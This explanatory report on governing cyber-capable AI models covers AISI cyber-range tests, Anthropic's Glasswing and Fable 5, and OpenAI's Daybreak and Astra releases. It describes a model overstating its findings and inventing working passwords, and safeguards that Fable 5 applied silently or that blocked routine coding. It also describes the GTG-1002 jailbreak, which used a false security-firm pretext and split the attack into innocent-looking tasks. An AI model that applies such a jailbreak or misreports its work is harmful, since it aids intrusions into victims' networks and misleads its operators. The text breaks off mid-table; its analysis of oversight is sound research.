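# Governing AI systems capable of offensive cyber operations

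## What these models can do, and who can hold them

An offensive cyber operation means entering, spying on, disrupting or damaging a computer system without its owner's permission. Criminals do it for money, while intelligence services and armed forces do it to collect secrets or disable something an adversary depends on. For decades nearly every step needed trained people, and their scarcity limited how many operations anyone could run at once. That limit has loosened because some general-purpose AI models, the same ones that draft letters and write software, can now carry out substantial parts of an operation, alone or with tools. Governance of these cyber-capable models depends largely on who may hold one and who can stop the holder.

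### The stages of an operation

Most operations begin with the attackers surveying the target from outside for a weakness, which may be a careless employee, a forgotten machine or a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or control. The attackers use an exploit, or simply a stolen password, to get into a first machine. It is rarely the machine they want, so they move through the network, picking up further passwords and permissions, until they reach the systems that matter. There they either copy data, which is espionage, or cause an effect, such as locking files for ransom or shutting down a service. Each stage depends on the one before it, so a model that is good at single steps may still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

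Defenders use the same skills as attackers. In penetration testing, a long-established trade, specialists break into a client's systems to find real weaknesses before an intruder does. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) traces arguments over such dual-use tools back to the 1990s. Testers differ from attackers in having the client's consent and in what they do with their findings, and neither difference is visible in the technical work. Developers therefore have no clean way to train a model to lose the attacker's skills but keep the defender's.

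These models can help defenders find flaws in their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 flaws in one version of it with the help of Claude Mythos Preview. The American company Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, under the name Project Glasswing. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* reports that an earlier Anthropic model had found 22 flaws in an older version of Firefox. The two searches covered different versions, so the counts give at best a rough comparison of the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British government's technology department, tried several recent models on its own systems, and each found something worth fixing.

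Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because attacking costs less than defending and people with little training can now run tools that once needed an expert. They allow that, in the long run, the same technology may make good defensive practice available to more people.

### Evidence from simulated attacks

AISI measures how well models can attack by testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model works without human help inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and work loop.

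AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

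With only ten attempts each, two models with the same middling success rate would differ by three or more finishes about a quarter of the time by chance, so the rise from three to six is by itself weak evidence of improvement. The count for GPT-5.5 has also changed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's first report on that model gave 2 finishes in 10.

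AISI also uses a broader measure of progress, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. It tests models on a set of shorter tasks and measures each task's length by the estimated time a human expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length models could manage was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because the set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time in AISI's tests.

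The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real network hard to attack. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders or defensive software, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, but that the tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The test also understates the model's ability in one respect, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and the usual unit of computing cost) and results were still improving at the cap.

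By July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Meanwhile, AISI spent five months on a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has far stronger security controls, and its builders planted no route through it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review the design. The model's task was to gain administrator control of the research part of the network.

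AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth. The small samples matter much less when the results differ this sharply. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

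Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. These safeguards are the refusal training, automated classifiers and account monitoring that developers use to try to prevent misuse. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords, so the test shows little about how they would get in from outside.

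The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) nonetheless quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' skill, since a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the result. It describes the danger to a given company less well, because the company may have an alert security team, which the test did not include. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British organisations unaided.

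### The GTG-1002 campaign

Evidence from live operations is thinner, and most of it comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it named GTG-1002 and judged with "high confidence" to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

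The human operators chose the targets and built a harness around Claude Code that broke each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. They also told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. This kind of input is called a jailbreak because it gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Claude then surveyed the targets, found and tested weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from survey to attack or to choose which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, the model worked for one to four hours and the human reviewer for two to ten minutes.

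The percentage is a share of labour, and people still made most of the important decisions. Their approvals did not make anyone safer. Happe and colleagues point out that, in general, a human check helps a well-meaning operator avoid accidents but does nothing against a malicious one, who will approve the attack.

Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. By then the deception had let the intruders into several networks. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned the victims it thought it should, and worked with the authorities.

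When this account came out, some outside security researchers questioned whether the model had really worked with so little help. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders recognise the same intruder. The report names no victim, gives no grounds for the attribution to China, and bases the 80 to 90% figure only on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had put the peak at thousands of requests per second. There were thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Other parts of the report are evidence against its being an advertisement. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented it, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The operators also relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking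 tools.

The campaign is best taken as good evidence that a capable group could hand most of the routine work of an intrusion to a commercial model in 2025, though it reveals little about how much the group gained by doing so. Later cases went further. Happe and colleagues cite JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out alone.

### Three kinds of holder

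Anthropic could end the campaign's use of Claude because Claude is a closed model, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, private because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Whether a model is closed or open-weight determines what a government or a company can still do once it is in use.

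The developer of a closed model is the easiest holder to govern. It can monitor for misuse, tighten its safeguards when someone bypasses them, restrict the model to chosen customers or withdraw it altogether. A government can order it to do any of these things, since it has premises, staff and a bank account. But the developer can monitor only its own service, and a patient attacker may be deep in a victim's network before it detects the misuse. The developer also holds a version of the model without safeguards, which its customers normally do not, and outsiders depend heavily on how it handles that version.

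Anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without going through a provider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists real advantages: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own needs and rely on it not to change or vanish. But running a model this way also removes most of the controls on misuse. Anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training easily, and providers cannot monitor or ban someone using a copy on a private machine. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards did little to hinder it. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models of similar skill.

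Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. A rule about open weights therefore has to apply to developers before release or punish attackers afterwards. There is little time to act before release, because AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skill, and Haigh expects them to match the Zero Energy result during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

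A state can obtain a model as a developer's customer, download one, or build its own. The law sets it apart from other holders. An intelligence officer who breaks into a foreign ministry's computers under proper orders usually commits no crime in his own country, whereas a private person who did the same would. The main American statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, exempts the lawfully authorised work of law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act lets the intelligence services hack under a warrant that a minister issues and a judge approves. The target country may still charge the officer, though it can seldom arrest him.

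The restraint on a state therefore has to come mostly from its own chain of authority, the ordered set of people who may approve, direct and stop an act, and who answer for it. Armed forces have rules for such approval, written for operations that people carry out at human speed. A supplier can also restrain a state, but only while the state depends on it. If Anthropic's attribution is right, GTG-1002 was a state operation running on a foreign company's service, and the company could shut it out. It could not have done so if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

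## Anthropic's selected partners for Mythos Preview

A developer that runs its own model can choose its customers in advance as well as ban them afterwards. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview generally. Instead, organisations it had chosen would use the model to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Anthropic made this decision itself. It had discussed the model's abilities with American officials, but it cited no law requiring it to withhold the model and no authority that had approved its choice of partners.

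### Why Anthropic held the model back

Earlier Claude models were good at finding flaws but could seldom turn one into a working exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, described a large improvement. Its authors work on Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. In a test using flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a hijacked page, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's computer.

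The model also reduced the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and by the next morning it had produced a complete exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) later named the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

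Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for offensive cyber operations. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which rival developers are also pursuing. If that explanation is right, restricting access to the model could only delay the spread of this ability.

### Who received it, and on what terms

Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others, which it described only as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure.

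Partners could scan their own code and open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other connected devices, and run penetration tests. Because penetration testing requires a model that will carry out attacks, partners were getting a more dangerous tool than a code scanner.

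Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups, of which $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers can use donations to pay people to write fixes, while the credits cover only Anthropic's own product. In return, partners would share what they learned as far as they were able, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days.

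On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included organisations in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic now defined its criterion more exactly, as whether a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

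### From discovery to repair

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a correction, called a patch, and they install it. For flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software, the model first estimates the severity. Human experts then reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists, and send a report to the maintainer. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In the meantime, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a document, which will let Anthropic prove later that it already held the report, but not that the report was sound.

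By 22 May, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The partners reported that total, and Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws had been verified or fixed. Anthropic also reported that Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that Mozilla had fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws.

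Anthropic published much fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, to be as serious as the model had estimated. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported closer agreement, with experts giving exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases.

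Far fewer flaws had been patched. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, some based on the model's rating alone, and knew of patches for 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws at the same date, but its count seems to include minor flaws.

Anthropic said the number was low because the 90 days had not run out, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws. The comparison suggests that a lack of access to the strongest model did not hold repairs back.

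### Whether a head start protects users

Anthropic argues that restricting the model lets defenders who have it first fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Carlini and colleagues support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers at first, as people had feared, but defenders now routinely use them to test important open-source code. Like Happe and colleagues, Carlini's team thinks attackers may gain more from language models at first, but it expects defenders to gain more in the end. The comparison is limited because a fuzzer only exposes a crash, while Mythos Preview can also write the exploit.

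A head start works only if patches reach users before others gain the same capability. The following timeline illustrates this with invented dates. It follows two flaws that the model finds on the same day and assumes that attackers get a comparable model 180 days later. In June, Anthropic expected many rival companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

| Day | Flaw in a large company's product | Flaw in a volunteer project |
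|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model finds it | The model finds it |
| 14 | Engineers confirm it | It waits for a human check |
| 28 | The company issues a patch | It is still waiting |
| 60 | Nearly all users have installed the patch | The maintainer receives a report |
| 150 | | The maintainer issues a patch |
| 180 | Attackers get a comparable model | Attackers get a comparable model |
| 240 | | A hospital with old equipment installs the patch |

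The company's customers are protected in time, but the hospital spends 60 days exposed to attackers who have the new model. The patch adds to the hospital's danger because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifier of a known Linux flaw and the code change that fixed it. The model wrote a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000, a job that has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Delays in installing patches therefore become much more dangerous once attackers have such a model.

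The real head start was also shorter against some rivals than others. By May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish the same simulated corporate attack. That did not make the capability available to every attacker, since OpenAI could limit its less guarded versions to verified users. Open-weight models would make it available to everyone, and if they lagged by the four to seven months AISI estimated, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

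ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* warns that a large store of known but unrepaired flaws could become a target. On 22 May, Anthropic held 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Leaving them undiscovered would not have made the software safer, but finding them created a list that could be stolen.

The head start probably gave users real protection where the organisation that found a flaw could also fix it and push the patch to them automatically, as Mozilla can with Firefox. The May figures give much less reason to think that it protected people who depend on volunteer-maintained software or on machines that nobody updates.

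### Who chooses, and who waits

Through Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could defend themselves with the best tool available, and those it left out could not appeal to a public body. Its choices also had commercial consequences, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and their cloud services would sell the model to participants when the credits ran out.

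Patches also help people outside the programme. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every user, including Microsoft's competitors, can install the fix. Choosing organisations whose code many others use was therefore a defensible way to spread the benefit. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually take over this kind of work.

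Anthropic still decides who gets access, but through a more formal process. On 6 October it moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of an enlarged scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, which allows them to develop exploits and run authorised penetration tests, and they must show evidence of expertise. The top tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Every tier prohibits extortion and physical damage, among other things. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after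 seven days.

Some critics doubted that the model needed a restricted release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Altman sells a competing product, and Anthropic gained publicity from the restriction. But AISI's tests, which Anthropic did not run, support the claim that the model was unusually capable. The tests do not show whether a public release with safeguards in April would have been worse than the restricted one.

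Small operators had to wait longest for direct access. A local water company benefits from patches only if they fix products it uses, and it may have nobody to install them or check its own systems. Poorer countries face a similar difficulty on a larger scale, because software written for one country's tax office or banks is unlikely to meet a test based on harm to 100 million people. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, which Analytics Insight described as working closely with the United States. Anthropic said it intended to reach much further.

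In August, Anthropic offered a way to avoid having to trust each user. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a plan to let defenders use products that run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the background. The customer gets a suggested patch or a security alert but cannot ask the model for an exploit. This makes wide access safer because a malicious customer has much less room to steer the model. Anthropic also added $35 million in credits for open-source security, which The Next Web (2026) took as a sign of where the bottleneck lies. Credits can pay for automating some of the checking and patching, but a small operator still needs someone to act on the results.

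### The reported access by outsiders

Each added partner also increased the risk that the model would leak. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access.

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the evidence consisted of documents, an unnamed source, screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly gained access with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group then guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

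Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond them. When Jungco described the case in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, the investigation was still open and the supplier had not been publicly named.

The live demonstration makes it likely that the group had access. The evidence that the group did no harm is weaker, since the claim that it avoided cyber work comes from the unnamed source. Lindner said that China must already have breached the model too, but he inferred this from how easily a forum had got in and offered no direct evidence.

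According to these accounts, the group got in through a contractor to Anthropic, so more careful selection of partners would not have prevented this. The group gained use of the model but, as far as anyone has reported, not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the group had reportedly used the model for two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with close monitoring of such a restricted model. The October scheme has rules relevant to this weakness. Organisations with Red Team Access may approve at most 75 users, and must attest that they run background checks and use login methods that protect against the use of stolen passwords.

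### Fable 5, the guarded public version

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, nobody else had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Glasswing partners moved to Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, while everyone else received Fable 5 with the safeguards in place.

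In Fable 5, automated classifiers look for requests that involve cyber security, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic justified the release partly by citing tests of these safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, outside testers, whom Anthropic paid for any weaknesses they found, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Narrower jailbreaks may still exist. Later in June, a US export-control order suspended access to both models.

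Developers complained that the classifiers also flagged routine programming, especially in languages such as C and Rust that give close control over a computer's memory. They said that words like "unsafe" in a file could be enough to trigger a classifier, although "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust. Anthropic acknowledged that, out of caution, it blocked some tasks that were unlikely to be dangerous.

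Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes sessions spent drafting letters or summarising documents, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards activated for professional software testers.

Fable 5 also had safeguards on work to develop advanced AI models, and these operated without notifying the user. After sharp criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible.

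The cyber restrictions were visible from the start, but security professionals had no quick way to get them lifted. In June, the verification scheme reduced blocks for approved applicants, but only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Professionals outside Glasswing could not apply for direct use of a Mythos model until October.

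## OpenAI's verified users and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Security professionals whom Anthropic had not chosen could apply to OpenAI instead. On 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives users who verify their identity a model that refuses fewer of their security requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that defenders and attackers often send the same requests, so the company decided to consider who sends a request as well as its content.

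### From a pilot to Daybreak

Individuals began with an automated identity check. A company called Persona processes a photo of the person's government ID, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Teams that wanted a still more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI's rules against stealing data, making malicious software and testing systems without permission still applied to everyone.

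OpenAI enlarged the scheme on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. It could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, as defenders usually must when studying malicious software. Because the model was more permissive, OpenAI gave it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

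Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate. OpenAI also opened the scheme to vetted users in federal, state and local government.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more willing to help with security tasks than GPT-5.5, rather than more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples. In the first, a user asked for an exploit for a published flaw. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions, but for a verified user it wrote the exploit and a practice server to try it on. In the second, the user asked the model to run the exploit against a live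 address. GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

Nothing in the second request showed that the user had permission to test that address. OpenAI vets users in advance and holds them responsible for staying within their authority, so it knows much more about the user than about the next target.

By summer the scheme was part of a larger programme called Daybreak, which began in May according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. According to the company's description, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security. The table shows the levels that OpenAI listed on its help page in November.

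| Access | What the user must prove | What the model will do | What remains in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing about security work | Review and patch code, help plan defences | All standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals: identity, an age of at least 18, a paid plan and a physical security key. Organisations: who they are, their expertise and the defensive work they plan | Confirm flaws, analyse malicious software and check patches, with fewer refusals on several models but not on Astra | Most safeguards and misuse monitoring |
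| Daybreak Red | Organisations only: separate approval and stronger verification | Develop exploits and run authorised penetration tests, using GPT-5.6 Cyber or a less guarded Astra | Some safeguards, misuse monitoring and tighter access controls |
| GPT-6 Cyber | A Red organisation's further approval for this model and a verified security set-up | The same work as Red, with a stronger specialised model | The Red controls, plus extra checks on risky requests |

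An approved organisation must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects. Approval does not include Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps no copy of what a customer sends. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the use of its permissive models with Zero Data Retention, because it would know less about who was using them and why.

Ordinary members may not use Daybreak on behalf of their customers. Security firms that want to can join a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. The partner keeps control of the model and agrees the limits of each job with the customer. This brings the models to organisations with no security experts of their own, but OpenAI depends on the partner to check that a customer owns the systems it wants tested.

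### High and Critical capability

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide what safeguards a model needs. The framework covers only severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two levels for cybersecurity.

A model is rated High if it removes an existing bottleneck to larger-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must protect such a model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The company must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself before using it on a large scale internally.

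The Critical threshold is much higher. A model meets it if, with suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

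For misuse, OpenAI can argue that the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, that monitoring will stop abusers in time, or that the people with access will not cause severe harm. Trusted Access is mainly a way to support the last claim. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, calls the High standard "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework is even vaguer about the Critical standard, since all its examples of safeguards are for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

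### Astra's staged release

OpenAI was still planning that update when Astra approached the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said recent tests meant the company could not rule out a Critical rating. The company restricted Astra's network access, increased monitoring and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised that the company would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this work had begun.

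On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

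This is strong evidence of skill, but the expert assessments OpenAI described cover one browser and one operating system, and the definition refers to "many" systems. A cautious company has good reason to apply the rating before it can prove that a model meets every part of the definition. In a later outside test by AISI, Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every run it completed, which supports the rating.

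OpenAI also declared in the announcement that the safeguards were sufficient for release. They had to prevent malicious users from building zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took unprompted. OpenAI listed the protections and some test results, but gave no threshold that outsiders could use to check its conclusion. It had continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls during August. Whether that complied with the rule to halt depends on when OpenAI had specified an adequate standard, and the company itself judged when it had done so.

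AFP reported that the release of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers got access for advanced security work. OpenAI said access through Daybreak Blue would follow. In November, Daybreak Blue members still had Astra only with its standard safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on extending access to them.

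Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals. It applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and its monitoring of high-risk users now takes in more context. The added context matters because the GTG-1002 operators had split their attacks into tasks that looked innocent on their own.

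Additional classifiers monitor Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action and continue, but the task stops for customers who access the model through their own software.

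### Why most alarms are false

Such interruptions are hard to avoid because malicious use is rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000, or 0.1%, are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 950 and miss 50, but it would also flag 9,990 innocent sessions. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms would be correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take a person more than 1,800 hours.

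A second check helps remove false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 855 true alarms and 500 false ones would remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms would be true. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes. OpenAI monitors its own research this way, with simple detectors that run constantly and pass suspicious activity to more expensive automated investigators. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of that research.

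Verifying identity helps in another way, by separating groups with different base rates, meaning different shares of malicious sessions. Suppose that 100,000 of the million sessions come from verified professionals and that only 20 of those are malicious. Professionals also cause most of the false alarms, say 6,000, because their legitimate work looks so much like an attack. The same classifier then gives these results:

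| Group | Sessions | Malicious | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
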